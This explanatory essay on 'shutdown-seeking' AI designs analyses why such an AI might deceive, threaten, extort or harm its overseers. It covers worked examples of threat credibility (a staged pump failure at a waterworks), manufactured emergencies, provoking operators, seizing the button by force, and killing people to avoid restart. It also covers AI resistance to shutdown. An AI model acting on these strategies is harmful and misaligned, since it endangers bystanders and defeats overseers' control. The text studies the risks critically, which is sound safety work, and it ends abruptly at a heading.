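# Coercion, threats and deception by an AI that wants to be shut down

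## What is a shutdown-seeking AI, and why would anyone build one?

A shutdown-seeking AI is a system whose only or strongest final goal is its own shutdown. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and a sub-goal as a means to something else. Some AI safety researchers propose building such a system as a failsafe. Its designers would keep the off-switch out of its reach and promise access in return for useful work. If the system ever became capable enough to escape their control, it should switch itself off.

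The proposal responds to an older puzzle, the shutdown problem: how to design a capable agent that lets people turn it off.

### The shutdown problem

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, imagined an agent with a button that stops it, and programmers who may or may not press that button. They looked for a utility function (a rule that scores outcomes, so that the agent picks whichever action has the highest expected score) under which the agent would behave properly towards the button. In outline there are three requirements:

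1. The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It neither prevents the pressing nor causes it.
3. Otherwise it does its work competently.

This compact version comes from the philosopher Elliott Thornley, and Thorstad (2026) reproduces his wording in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. The 2015 list has five items because it counts preventing and causing separately and adds that any new agents the system builds must also obey shutdown commands. The button stands for any mechanism, physical or not, that turns the system off. Soares and colleagues chose this case because shutdown is the crudest form of correction, which makes it a small model of the larger problem of correcting an AI that has the wrong goals.

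None of this is hard for simple programs. On their account, it becomes hard once an agent is capable enough to consider disabling the shutdown code, blocking access to the button, talking the programmers out of pressing it, or building successors that have no button.

An AI might try to prevent or delay its own shutdown, which is called shutdown resistance, because being switched off would keep it from achieving its goal. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) quotes at length the standard illustration, which comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If a machine has the objective of fetching coffee and someone switches it off on the way, there will be no coffee, so staying on becomes a sub-goal of fetching coffee. The same holds for curing cancer or computing digits of pi. The machine needs no fear of death or attachment to its own existence. *The Off-Switch Game*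 (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) explains that even a robot otherwise indifferent between life and death must avoid death if death would keep it from its goal. The general claim that a wide range of final goals lead to the same few sub-goals is called instrumental convergence.

Thorstad accepts that staying on helps with most goals taken one at a time, but disputes how much follows from this, because an agent may have many goals at once, and respect for what people want could be among them. Such an agent might stop on request even though stopping sets back some of its other goals. To predict resistance, one would have to say which goals the agent has and how it weighs them. This seems right, and it makes the prediction conditional where it had covered nearly all agents: an agent will tend to resist unless something else among its goals outweighs the advantage of staying on. Designers still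 have a problem, since they have to give the agent a goal that outweighs this advantage and get it right.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, also describe a formal exception to the rule that agents want to stay on. They studied idealised learning agents that maximise reward, and modelled death as a state that gives zero reward. Whether such an agent seeks or avoids death then depends on whether its rewards are negative or positive. An agent that expects one point at each of its ten remaining steps would forfeit ten points by shutting down now, so it avoids shutdown. If two points are subtracted from every step, it expects to lose ten points by carrying on, so it prefers to stop, although it still ranks the various ways of spending ten steps exactly as before. Martin and his co-authors suggested that this might serve as a tripwire,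 a mechanism that shuts an AI down automatically when it shows signs of danger. They left the full analysis of the shutdown problem to others.

### Goldstein and Robinson's proposal

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson posted a draft of *Shutdown-seeking AI* on the forum LessWrong in May 2023, and *Philosophical Studies* published the finished paper in 2024. They object that the usual strategy, giving an AI goals that match human ones, relies on goals that are hard to state and hard to reach. They propose instead what they call beneficial goal misalignment, which means giving the AI a goal that is easy to state, easy to reach and of no use to anybody, then arranging matters so that the AI can reach it only by doing something people want.

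Their candidate is shutdown. Measured against the three requirements, the choice is a deliberate trade. An AI that wants to stop will certainly stop when someone presses the button, and it has no reason to prevent the pressing. But it has every reason to cause it, which the second requirement also forbids. (Thorstad, for his part, drops that prohibition, since an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage its own shutdown.)

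Left to itself, a shutdown-seeking AI would press its shutdown button within a second of starting. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes such an agent as fairly safe but not very useful. Goldstein and Robinson therefore pair the shutdown goal with an "unfriendly environment", meaning barriers in the AI's surroundings or design that keep it from shutting down too early. There are two ways past a barrier. The overseers, who decide whether the AI shuts down, can lift it once the AI has done enough of what they asked, or the AI can get past it alone, using a capability that the designers regard as dangerous.

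In their main example, the AI's goal is to press a shutdown button kept in a safe that opens only to someone who can crack cryptographic codes. The overseers offer access to the safe in exchange for completed tasks. While the AI cannot hack, working is its best route to the button. If it learns to hack, the most direct use of the new skill is to open the safe and press the button, so the AI shuts itself down when it might otherwise have broken into someone's network. In one variant, the shutdown protocol is on a website, so an AI that gains internet access can use it. In another, a robot is kept in a locked room with its shutdown button in the room next door, so it can reach the button if it gets out.

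In another example, the AI's own obedience, rather than a lock, keeps it from shutting down. The designers want an AI that obeys commands, but they worry that it might learn to disobey. They give it the goal of shutdown and then command it not to shut itself down. It stays on and does its work as long as it follows orders. If it becomes able to defy them, it defies this one first and shuts down.

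In all these cases the barrier has to be the right strength. Goldstein and Robinson's draft of *Shutdown-Seeking AI* required that the AI be able to shut down if, and only if, it develops a dangerous capability. The published version relaxes this requirement. If the barrier is too weak, the AI shuts down before it is dangerous, which wastes some of its usefulness but harms nobody. A barrier that is too strong is worse, because the AI can then have a dangerous capability and no way to shut itself down. This mistake is easy to make. For example, code-breaking is only one part of hacking, and an AI might become good at another part while still being unable to open the safe.

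Goldstein and Robinson claim three benefits:

- Shutdown is easier to define and to reward in training than a goal such as human flourishing.
- An AI that has shut down cannot go on gathering resources to make doubly sure of its success, as an AI told to produce a thousand paperclips might.
- The goal works as a tripwire, because an AI that gains a dangerous capability turns itself off without anyone having had to watch for it.

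The first claim has attracted the most doubt. Goldstein and Robinson suggest defining shutdown as a fall in computing power below some threshold, and training the AI in a setting where it earns a large reward each time it presses a shutdown button. They concede that such an AI might come to value pressing the button for its own sake, and so have a reason to disconnect the button and keep pressing it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes another way the training could fail, in which an agent learns to value the steps towards shutdown as well as shutdown itself, and may stay on indefinitely to keep taking those steps.

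Designers would also have to specify what must stop. One commenter on the draft asked what it would mean for a language model to shut "itself" off when many copies are running at once, some of them modified, and when the model can write and train new ones. The reply was that an AI with human-level general intelligence would presumably have some representation of what counts as itself, and that designers could define the goal in terms of that. This answer relies heavily on a concept nobody has yet specified. Soares and colleagues had already raised a more practical version of the difficulty. An AI that is halfway through constructing a building when the shutdown signal arrives could drop its control of the heavy machinery at once and endanger people nearby, or spend days taking apart what it had built. "Shut down" is not easy to define, though it is surely easier than "promote human flourishing".

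### Other versions of the idea

GreaterWrong's *Tripwire* index dates Goldstein and Robinson's draft to 31 May 2023 and lists a short post by Eric Zhang with the same central idea from twelve days earlier. Zhang's post, *Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire*, is named after creatures in the cartoon *Rick and Morty* who exist to complete one task and then vanish, and who find existence painful until they do. Zhang did not know whether anyone had proposed the idea before.

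In Zhang's version, the operators give the AI an ordinary task and a "tripwire problem" whose solution lets it shut itself down. The problem should be hard enough that the AI is normally better off doing its task, but easy enough that the AI solves it long before it could do anything drastic. Different problems would detect different capabilities. A puzzle slightly outside the AI's permitted field would detect thinking beyond that field, and a puzzle visible only to a system that understands its own situation would detect that understanding. Zhang acknowledged that there might be no problem of suitable difficulty, and that the tripwires might encourage the abilities they are supposed to detect.

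Several readers of Goldstein and Robinson's draft said the idea was old, but none pointed to an earlier proposal for building such agents. Goldstein and Robinson had the impression that Soares and colleagues had briefly considered shutdown-seeking agents, then dismissed them in favour of agents that are indifferent to the shutdown button.

Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, took up the idea in a March 2026 paper, which credits Martin and his co-authors as well as Goldstein and Robinson. He compares the arrangement to the safety valve on a boiler, which opens when the pressure reaches a set level. He distinguishes two ways of making the AI useful. Its designers can give it shutdown as a primary goal and the task as a secondary one, to pursue if it can't achieve the first. Or they can give it no goal but shutdown, and promise to switch it off if it does the task reasonably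 well. Under the second arrangement, the AI does the task only to get switched off, so it has to believe that people will keep their promise.

Conitzer also considers the worry that the AI would spend all its time trying to escape and none on its task. He answers that a well-designed setup would soon make escape attempts unpromising, so an AI that decides sensibly would give up and turn to its work. He presents the shutdown goal as an addition to other safety methods and calls the basic argument "anything but watertight".

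### The overseers as a route to the button

Slime Mold Time Mold's blog post *A Stupid Idea for AI Alignment* (August 2026) reduces the requirement to an ordering of difficulty. Doing the task must be easiest for the AI, shutting itself down harder, and killing people harder still. The post is half a joke, but its ordering shows a gap in the safe, the locked room and the tripwire puzzles. They control how hard it is for the AI to reach the button by itself, but the overseers can reach it at any time.

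The overseers of a shutdown-seeking AI must be able to turn it off in case it misbehaves. An AI that cannot reach its off-switch could therefore give them a reason to press the switch, instead of doing the work they want. Soares and colleagues warned in 2015 that an agent with a strong enough incentive to be shut down might deliberately cause harm to convince its programmers to do it. A reader of Zhang's post asked whether the AI wouldn't simply "bully the operators". If the barrier is instead an order not to shut down, the person who gave the order can withdraw it, and Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge that this design gives the AI an incentive to manipulate people into letting it stop.

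From here on, "pressure" means any attempt of this kind, whether by deception, threat or actual harm. A useful AI needs some channel to the world, even if only text messages, and Conitzer notes that it could use the same channel to pressure the people at the other end. Its incentive to do so depends on what else it could do to earn its shutdown. One commenter on Goldstein and Robinson's draft thought the problem was minor for small, easy jobs. But for the work people would most want from a very capable AI, such as automating safety research, the commenter expected it to be far easier for the AI to fail so badly that its overseers shut it down than to do the work.

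## Why would it put pressure on the people who hold the button?

An AI has a reason to make people press its shutdown button if it expects a better outcome, by its own standards, with the button pressed than without. Shutdown does not have to be its only goal. Soares and colleagues demonstrated this with a small model of an agent that has two sets of standards, one for when the button is pressed and one for when it is not.

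### An agent with a two-part utility function

In the model, the agent takes an action, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent sees which they did before taking a final action. It chooses both actions to maximize its expected score. If the programmers don't press the button, a normal utility function sets the score, which is their first attempt to write down what they want done. If they press it, a shutdown utility function sets the score instead, giving a high fixed score for shutting down and a low one for anything else.

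After a press this works as intended, because shutting down is then the best option left. The trouble lies in the agent's earlier action, which can affect which of the two functions will apply. Suppose the agent can behave normally, which leaves a probability p that the programmers press the button, or manipulate them, which raises the probability to q. Manipulation takes effort away from the task, so it lowers the normal score from v to v − k. Shutting down after a press scores c. The expected scores are:

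- behaving normally: (1 − p) × v + p × c
- manipulating: (1 − q) × (v − k) + q × c

The agent prefers to manipulate when (q − p) × (c − v) is greater than (1 − q) × k. Soares and colleagues proved that this preference holds whenever c is above some value, which can be calculated from the inequality. With made-up figures of v = 10, k = 2, p = 0.1 and q = 0.6, that value is 11.6.

The damage to the task, k, lowers the agent's score only if the manipulation fails, because the normal utility function no longer applies once somebody presses the button. In this model, an agent that is confident of getting its button pressed therefore expects to lose almost nothing by wrecking the job.

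If c is too low, the agent has the opposite incentive and will use resources to keep people away from the button. Setting c equal to the best normal score available removes both incentives, but the easier manipulation is, the more exact the match has to be. The match also tends not to last. An agent that starts out balanced gains a reason to prevent the press if it wins the lottery and can achieve more by staying on, or a reason to cause the press if its prospects collapse. So even an AI with an ordinary task and no built-in wish to stop could start seeking shutdown when the task goes badly. Soares and colleagues went on to study a correction term that keeps the two scores level as prospects change.

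### Shutdown as the only goal

An agent whose only goal is to be shut down is the extreme case. It gets nothing from normal operation, so v and k are both zero, and manipulation benefits it whenever it makes a button press even slightly more likely.

The model overstates the AI's incentive to apply pressure because it gives overseers only one chance to press the button. If overseers do not shut a real AI down today, they may do so next month. Pressure that fails could make them wait longer, and that delay is the only drawback such an AI would care about.

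The AI can also get the button pressed by doing its task, because the overseers have promised to press it in return. Goldstein and Robinson's arrangement depends on this. If the AI has no secondary goal, the prospect of shutdown is its only reason to work, so designers cannot remove its incentive to get the button pressed without also removing its reason to work. They have to make honest work the best route to shutdown, but they control only some of the factors that affect which route is best.

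### From incentive to action

An agent may not act on an incentive it has. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) sets out conditions under which an agent will act, and they cover a wider class of agents than the expected-score maximisers above. When Thornley writes that an agent "wants" something, he means only that it behaves as if it did.

His First Theorem concerns an agent with three options: leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. Each option changes the probability of a press and nothing else. The theorem compares "lotteries", meaning sets of possible futures with the probabilities that the agent gives them, and it has six conditions:

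- **Option Set Independence:** the agent's preference between two lotteries does not depend on what else is available.
- **Backward Induction:** the agent predicts what it would choose or get at the next step after each possible action, and judges its present actions by those predictions.
- **Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation:** the agent is indifferent between futures that differ only in whether it tried to manipulate the button.
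- **Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries:** moving probability between prospects that the agent ranks equally makes no difference to it.
- **Transitivity:** an agent that likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Better Chances:** the agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y as the alternative, to a lower chance.

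An agent that meets all six conditions and prefers what it expects after the button is pressed will reliably try to cause a press. The proof treats each of the agent's three options as a mixture of the same two prospects, "pressed" and "not pressed". By Better Chances, the agent chooses the mixture that makes its preferred prospect most likely.

Thornley's Second Theorem addresses why an ordinary agent would have any preference about its button. It uses Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness, where Completeness means that the agent can rank any two lotteries, if only as equal. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers facts. Its life can be short or long, it can discover between zero and five facts in either, and it prefers more facts when the length is the same. That makes 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. The agent can be neutral between the two lives in at most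 six pairs, so in at least 30 it has a preference about when it shuts down. The theorem is hardly needed for a shutdown-seeking AI, since its designers gave it that preference on purpose.

Designers could try to build an AI that breaks one of the six conditions. An agent without Backward Induction does not think even one step ahead, so it would be of little use. Thornley regards Better Chances as close to a minimum for sensible action under uncertainty. The natural condition to break is indifference to manipulation, because designers could try to train the AI to dislike tampering with its button. Thornley doubts that anyone could be confident of the result. If trainers penalise an agent for physically blocking a person's way to the button, it may learn to dislike only that act, and not misleading arguments, threats or decoy buttons. The dislike might also be too weak to stop the agent when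 an unusually good opportunity arises. His examples are about preventing a press, but the same doubts apply to an AI that wants its button pressed.

### Four routes to shutdown

A shutdown-seeking AI behind a barrier has roughly four ways to get what it wants.

| Route | What the AI must be able to do | What brings the shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Do the task | The work itself | Overseers accept the result and keep their promise |
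| Reach the button | Get past the barrier | The AI presses it |
| Deceive | Make overseers believe something false, such as that it has malfunctioned or has finished the job | Overseers act on the false belief |
| Coerce | Threaten harm, or cause it | Overseers give in, or press the button to stop the harm |

Pressure takes two forms, deception and coercion. It matters mainly when the AI can influence its overseers but cannot yet reach the button. An AI that can easily pass the barrier has little use for pressure, since it can press the button without anyone's agreement. If it can neither pass the barrier nor influence people, its only way to get shut down is to do the task.

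This range could be wide. In Goldstein and Robinson's example of the button in a safe, the AI has to crack cryptographic codes, while alarming an overseer may take only a well-written message. Nothing in the design ensures that the AI can break the codes before it can alarm an overseer. A stronger safe worsens this problem by lengthening the period in which people are the weakest barrier.

Whether an AI that can apply pressure will do so depends on how soon each route is likely to lead to shutdown, and on how much the AI minds waiting.

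### An invented example

Suppose shutdown is worth 1 to an AI if it comes today, and each day of delay multiplies that value by a fixed factor. The AI has a task that takes 200 days, after which its overseers will certainly switch it off. It can instead pressure them to switch it off on day 5, which succeeds with probability 0.3. If the pressure fails, the overseers lose trust in the AI and keep it running until day 400.

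With a daily factor of d, work is worth d²⁰⁰ and pressure is worth 0.3 × d⁵ + 0.7 × d⁴⁰⁰.

| Daily factor | Time for shutdown to lose half its value | Value of work | Value of pressure | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 days | 0.134 | 0.298 | Pressure |
| 0.999 | 693 days | 0.819 | 0.768 | Work |

Both rows have the same overseers and the same odds. The AI in the second row makes the opposite choice only because it is more patient. The two options are worth the same to the AI at a daily factor of about 0.9956.

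A very patient AI in effect compares average delays. It chooses work, which takes 200 days, over pressure, which takes 281.5 days on average. An impatient AI places so little value on a shutdown 200 days away that a delay to day 400 hardly matters to it, but it places a high value on a 30% chance of stopping this week. Pressure beats work if its chance of success exceeds about 12% at a daily discount factor of 0.99, or about 46% at 0.999.

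These figures depend heavily on what happens after a failed attempt. If the overseers ignored it and the AI could still earn its shutdown by day 205, a delay of five days, even the patient AI would try pressure at any chance of success above roughly 2%.

### Patience

Thornley's Third Theorem links patience to more manipulation of the button, which may seem to contradict the example, but the theorem drops the assumption that the agent can manipulate the button without giving up any score. It requires Option Set Independence, Completeness, Transitivity, Pareto Indifference and Patience. Pareto Indifference makes two futures equally good if they have the same score at every step and the same time of shutdown. An agent is patient in a given case if it would give up some score now for a large enough gain later, and would refuse a small gain now if it meant a given loss later. In every such case,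 an agent that meets the conditions is willing to accept a lower score at an earlier step to prevent or cause a press at a later one, and the more patient it is, the more score it will give up.

In a made-up example, an agent that wants its button pressed scores 5 points today and will score 3 tomorrow if it stays on. It would turn down 2 extra points today if taking them meant scoring 0 tomorrow. It would also rather shut down tomorrow than stay on and score 3. By Transitivity, it prefers scoring 5 today and shutting down tomorrow to scoring 7 today and staying on tomorrow but scoring 0. It will therefore give up 2 points today to get its button pressed tomorrow.

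In Thornley's theorem, the agent gives something up first and affects the button afterwards. In the 200-day example, the reward for pressure comes on day 5, and most of the downside comes much later, as a delay until day 400. A patient agent gives more weight to whatever comes later, which is the benefit in the theorem and the downside in the example. The patient AI in the example still fits the theorem's pattern, because it works for 200 days to get its button pressed at the end.

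Patience would therefore be a poor safeguard. Suppose the AI could also spend 150 days preparing, perhaps by finding out what its overseers fear most, and then apply pressure with a 0.9 chance of success. If it failed, shutdown would again be delayed until day 400. At a discount factor of 0.999, this plan is worth 0.842, more than honest work at 0.819, so a patient AI would choose it. At 0.99, the plan is worth 0.201, less than the hasty attempt at 0.298, so an impatient AI would make a clumsy attempt in its first week, when its overseers may expect trouble.

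### When every step has a cost

An agent can have a reason to seek shutdown even if shutdown isn't an explicit part of its reward. If it loses points at every step, as in the ten-step example earlier, it does best by ending early. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* proves that an idealised agent of this kind, if it knows how its environment behaves, will take an action that leads to certain, immediate death whenever one is available. The agent doesn't need an explicit concept of death to do this.

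An AI that is penalized equally for each day it runs would choose between work and pressure in the same way as the AI in the invented example. If it loses one point a day, discounted by a factor of d, and runs for T days, its total is −(1 − dᵀ)/(1 − d). This total increases linearly with dᵀ, the quantity that decided the example. Without discounting, the AI would choose work, because the average delay is 200 days with work and 281.5 days with pressure.

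The proof covers only an agent that has a guaranteed way to die within reach, with no people who could keep it from its button. But Martin and his co-authors warned that a suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk, and that it would be hard to give it a relatively safe way to destroy itself.

They also found that an idealised agent that has to learn how its environment works becomes certain, in the long run, that it will survive on the path it is following, however dangerous that path is. This happens because it only observes histories in which it is still running. Yet it can go on believing that some different action would kill it. If a shutdown-seeking AI learned in this way, a long stretch of work without a shutdown could make it less confident that work leads to one, while untried options, including pressure, still seemed promising. The theorem describes a limit, however, so we can't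 use it to predict how much confidence such an AI would lose in 200 days.

### What the argument assumes about trained systems

All of this assumes an agent that plans ahead, has stable preferences, predicts its overseers' reactions fairly well, and wants shutdown for its own sake. Developers train modern AI systems by automated trial and error rather than writing a utility function into them, and, as Thornley stresses, they have little idea what goes on inside the result. The idealised agents in the results on death are not computable, and Martin and his co-authors thought it naive to expect all agents to behave like them.

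A system trained to seek shutdown might learn a narrower goal, such as pressing a particular button in a particular simulation. It would then have no reason to pressure anyone once in use. But the failsafe relies on the same goal, so the AI might also not switch itself off after escaping.

Training could also produce the lingering AI mentioned earlier, which stays on to keep taking steps towards shutdown. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* analyses what happens when a learned reward mixes up what people want with the steps that lead to it. One common method shows people pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and infers a reward from which ones they prefer. It assumes that people judge only what happens in the clip. If they also consider where the behaviour is heading, the method rewards promising steps as if they were valuable in themselves.

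A simple model illustrates how badly this can go. An agent spends most of its time in a common state that earns 0 points, then passes through a stepping stone, where it loses 1 point, and reaches a goal with a large reward before returning to the common state. If, to use invented figures, the goal earns 100 points and the agent waits an average of 100 steps in the common state, going round the loop earns about 0.97 points a step. If the learned reward mistakenly gives 5 points for the stepping stone, the loop appears to earn about 1.03 points a step, while staying on the stepping stone appears to earn 5. The agent therefore stays there forever and actually loses 1 point a step, which is the worst possible result.

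Something similar happened in an experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent had to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The reward it had learned from human feedback gave credit for promising positions, including the top rung, so the agent stayed there and never completed the level.

Shutdown has the features that make this failure likely. An agent can shut down only once, but it may be able to repeat the steps towards shutdown as often as it likes. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* argues this but reports no experiment on it.

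A lingering agent might still put pressure on its overseers. If training gave it credit for steps such as getting people to reach for the button, it might repeatedly alarm them, then calm them down before they pressed it.

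## Would it threaten people, or harm them outright?

A shutdown-seeking AI could threaten people or harm them, and it lacks the main reason other AIs have for holding back. When overseers find out that an ordinary AI is threatening people, they will try to switch it off, which would stop it from achieving its goal. A shutdown-seeking AI wants to be switched off. Whether it would go beyond threats depends largely on whether overseers believe them and on how much they would lose by switching it off.

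### Extortion for staples and extortion for shutdown

In the comments on Goldstein and Robinson's 2023 draft, one critic warned that a shutdown-seeking AI might threaten people with great suffering, or inflict it. Another reader saw no more risk in a shutdown goal than in any other goal that depends on how people behave. The critic answered by comparing two AIs that each threaten to blow up a building. One demands that people shut it down, and the other, which wants staples, demands $100 for a staples factory.

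The staples AI takes a risk by making a threat, because people may respond by shutting it down, and then it will make no more staples. Suppose, with invented figures, that it expects to make 100 tonnes of staples if it keeps running, and 20 tonnes more if it gets the factory. It gains 20 tonnes if people give it the factory and loses 100 if they shut it down, so the threat is worth making only if people are more than five times as likely to give in as to shut it down. The shutdown-seeking AI has no such risk to weigh, because shutting it down would both end the threat and give it what it wants.

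The staples AI has this reason for restraint only while people can shut it down. The critic deliberately left out a sentence about how an AI might deal with that risk, and soon withdrew from the thread because discussing such things in public might do harm.

The critic also argued that people who pay the staples AI have to trust it to leave the building alone, and it could come back next week and ask for $200. An AI that has been shut down can't set off a bomb or make a second demand, so overseers who already face a threat can reliably end the danger by giving in. But this also makes the threat more likely to work, because people are more willing to accept a bargain they can trust.

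The bargain is less trustworthy if the harm can continue after the AI is shut down. A bomb on a timer will still go off, and a malicious program will keep running on other people's computers. An AI that wanted a deal would do better to threaten harm that would end with its shutdown, or to show overseers how to stop any harm that wouldn't.

### When overseers would give in

The exchange can be set out as a short game:

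1. The AI either does its task or threatens some harm unless overseers press the button.
2. Overseers press the button or refuse.
3. If they refuse, the AI either carries out the threat or does not.

At the third step, a staples AI usually has little reason to carry out its threat, because an explosion makes no staples and would probably persuade people to shut the AI down. Overseers who realize this can treat the threat as a bluff. A shutdown-seeking AI does have a reason to carry out its threat if it can do further damage afterward, because the explosion makes overseers more likely to press the button. The critic saw no convincing reason for such an AI to stop at threats while it could still cause more harm if left running.

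At the second step, overseers who simply compare expected losses will press when

threatened harm × credibility > value of keeping the AI running.

Credibility here means the probability, in the overseers' judgement, that the AI will cause the harm if they refuse. The inequality assumes that pressing the button prevents the harm completely. Some invented figures show how large a threat has to be:

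| Value of keeping the AI running | Harm needed at 20% credibility | Harm needed at 80% credibility |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | more than $50 million | more than $12.5 million |
| $100 million | more than $500 million | more than $125 million |

The more useful an AI is, the more harm it has to threaten to get shut down. A handful of complaints might be enough to make owners turn off an AI that makes animal pictures for a service earning $1,000 a week. An AI whose drug research was worth $10 billion would have to threaten more than $12.5 billion of harm, even if its overseers thought it 80% likely to carry out the threat. This is awkward for the proposal, because people would most want a failsafe on the AIs that do the most valuable work.

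How large a threat the AI needs to make depends on the value of the work it has left to do. As a job nears its end, a smaller threat is enough, but the AI also has less to gain from making one because its promised shutdown is close.

Overseers may also care less about some harms than others. If a company keeps the profits from its AI and counts harm to strangers at a tenth of its real size, the AI must threaten strangers with $125 million of harm to have the same effect as threatening the company with a $12.5 million loss. The AI would therefore do better to threaten the company. If overseers were personally liable for harm to strangers, they would give in sooner, which would spare the strangers but let the AI succeed with smaller threats.

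Real overseers won't follow the inequality closely. Some would switch off a valuable system at the first alarming message, and others would refuse to bargain on principle. The inequality is still a useful guide to what the AI can change. The AI has little control over its own market value, but it can threaten more harm or make its threats more believable.

### How harm buys credibility

Suppose an AI claims to control the pumps at a waterworks and threatens to cause a flood that would do $30 million of damage unless its overseers shut it down. They think there is a 20% chance the claim is true and are sure the AI would act if it could, so the expected damage from refusing is $6 million. If the AI's work is worth $10 million, they refuse to shut it down.

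Another message would change little, since an AI with no access to any pump could write the same words. So the AI announces that a pump will stop at noon, and it does. The overseers think this had a 1 in 16 chance of happening by coincidence or trickery. Out of 100 such cases, the AI would have real control in 20, and the pump would stop in all of them. It would also stop in 5 of the other 80. The AI therefore has real control in 20 of the 25 cases where the pump stops, which raises the credibility of the threat to 80%. The expected damage is now $24 million, and the overseers press the button.

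An AI can often show that it is able to cause harm without doing much damage, for example by stopping a pump for a minute. Overseers who know that it wants to be shut down already have reason to think it is willing to cause harm. This weakens the argument that such an AI would have to cause real harm. But a harmless demonstration could fail if overseers suspected that the AI had staged it to feign danger, or believed that training had made the AI reluctant to hurt people. Actual casualties would remove the second doubt, and perhaps the first.

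An AI whose only final goal is shutdown would choose the harmless demonstration only if it was quicker or more likely to work than the alternatives. For the same reason, it might threaten or cause far more harm than it needed to. Suppose it doesn't know how large an expected loss its overseers will tolerate, and thinks their limit is equally likely to be anywhere between $5 million and $50 million. An expected loss of $20 million gives it a one in three chance of success, and $50 million makes success certain. The additional suffering doesn't matter to the AI, so it aims for $50 million.

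The critic also concluded, without the arithmetic, that causing a lot of harm makes shutdown more likely than causing a little, though the AI might make sure to leave enough operators alive to shut it down. Another reader of the draft thought that arranging thousands of deaths would certainly get an AI shut down.

That is probably true, but mass killing may still not be the AI's best plan. Large attacks generally take longer to prepare than small ones and give overseers more chances to notice and intervene. If stopping a pump is enough to get the AI shut down, killing many people adds delay and risk for no benefit. So the AI's preference for speed gives people some protection, but it is weak because it depends on the smaller harm being enough and the larger one being harder to arrange.

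### Manufactured emergencies

An AI can also create a real danger without making any demand, and let its overseers decide to shut it down. Soares and colleagues warned about this kind of case. Creating a real emergency largely avoids the problem of making a threat credible, because the overseers can see the danger. If the AI is worth $10 million, they have a financial reason to shut it down once the expected damage from leaving it running exceeds $10 million.

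An AI that creates an emergency to get itself shut down has to choose one that shutdown would end. If it manages the cooling system at a chemical plant and the temperature rises dangerously, the operators might decide that they need the AI more than ever. To get switched off, it has to make clear that it is causing the problem, so unlike most human saboteurs, it has a reason to leave evidence where people will find it.

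For harm to get the AI shut down, some of it must also lie in the future. Shutdown can't undo an explosion that has already happened, so overseers who consider only future consequences will shut the AI down because of what it might do next. An AI that understood this would hold back some of the harm it could do, or start something that got worse each day.

In the published paper, Goldstein and Robinson accept that an AI might behave in the most annoying or dangerous ways it can find to get shut down, and that an AI that learned to hack might use the skill to annoy or frighten people. This concession is significant because their main example assumes that an AI that learns to hack will go straight to the safe. If the safe has strong codes and the local hospital has weak ones, the AI might attack the hospital instead.

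### Provoking the overseers

The critic compared some of this behaviour to "suicide by cop", in which a person who wants to die provokes a police officer into shooting to protect people. Similarly, an AI might insult its users or ruin its work until its overseers shut it down. Unlike extortion, this kind of provocation doesn't require a demand.

Unlike the officer, who may not know the person's motive, the overseers chose the AI's goal themselves. This lets them ignore insults that they recognise as a ploy, but they still have to stop the AI if it is doing serious damage.

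The critic's central objection to the design was that it turns the off-switch, one of people's main protections against misbehaviour, into a reward for misbehaviour.

Goldstein and Robinson treat such behaviour as a sign that designers have set up the AI's environment badly. In their example, an AI that should be producing cute pictures of animals produces disturbing ones so that people will turn it off. They do, and they adjust the next version so that it gets less reward for disturbing pictures than for good work. Goldstein and Robinson argue that the shutdown goal lets designers fail safely and try again. This argument works for disturbing pictures, which do little harm and teach the designers something, but it doesn't work well for the exploding building, where people would die before the designers could try again.

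### Taking the button by force

The AI could also take control of the button without the overseers' consent. A robot might overpower a guard, or an AI with network access might lock its administrators out of their accounts and send the shutdown command itself. If it wanted only to be shut down, any violence would stop once it reached the button.

Goldstein and Robinson consider a more extreme possibility. An AI might worry that its attempt to shut down would fail and that people would prevent it from ever trying again, so it might disempower humanity first. They argue that making a reasonable attempt at shutdown straight away would be more reliable, because people who noticed the AI trying to disempower them might stop it from reaching its goal.

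The argument that the AI has no need to fight people works best when the barrier around its shutdown button is weak. Suppose, with invented figures, that the AI has a 90% chance of reaching the button directly and a 40% chance if it tries to overpower people first. It would go directly. If a much stronger barrier cut the direct attempt's chance to 1%, force would become the better of the two. The AI could still do its task or make threats, and either might be better than force.

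Whether the AI would harm people also depends on what it wants to happen after the shutdown. In *Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire*, Zhang reassures operators that they can turn the AI back on if they think it shut down wrongly. An AI that wants to stay off permanently would see this as a threat to its goal. One reader argued that such an AI's best strategy would be to create a successor that kills everyone and then shuts itself down, so that nobody is left to restart either of them. Zhang had already listed killing the operators, or all humans, as a way the goal might go wrong.

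This also complicates the critic's claim that overseers can trust the bargain. They can trust the AI to stop because it will be off, but it has no such assurance that they will leave it off, and it can't respond to a broken promise after shutting down. An AI that cared about this would want a guarantee first, and the surest one would be that nobody could restart it.

Goldstein and Robinson think an AI that wants to be shut down temporarily might set up cyber defences to protect itself while it is off. They expect an AI that wants permanent shutdown to have less reason to secure its position, but they worry about some versions of that goal. An AI with access to a bomb might destroy itself along with a large part of the population. An AI that regarded every copy and every similar system as part of itself might try to destroy the whole world to make sure no part of itself survived.

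Zhang answered these worries by proposing that the AI be very short-sighted. It would gain abilities in small steps and shut itself down as soon as it could, before it had time to develop grander plans. An AI that cares only about being off *now* has no motive to kill the people who might restart it. But short-sightedness also makes a quick threat more attractive than months of work, as in the 200-day example. Designers who train the AI to ignore the distant future may trade a small chance of a catastrophic plan for a larger chance of a crude threat in the first week.

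### Giving in at once

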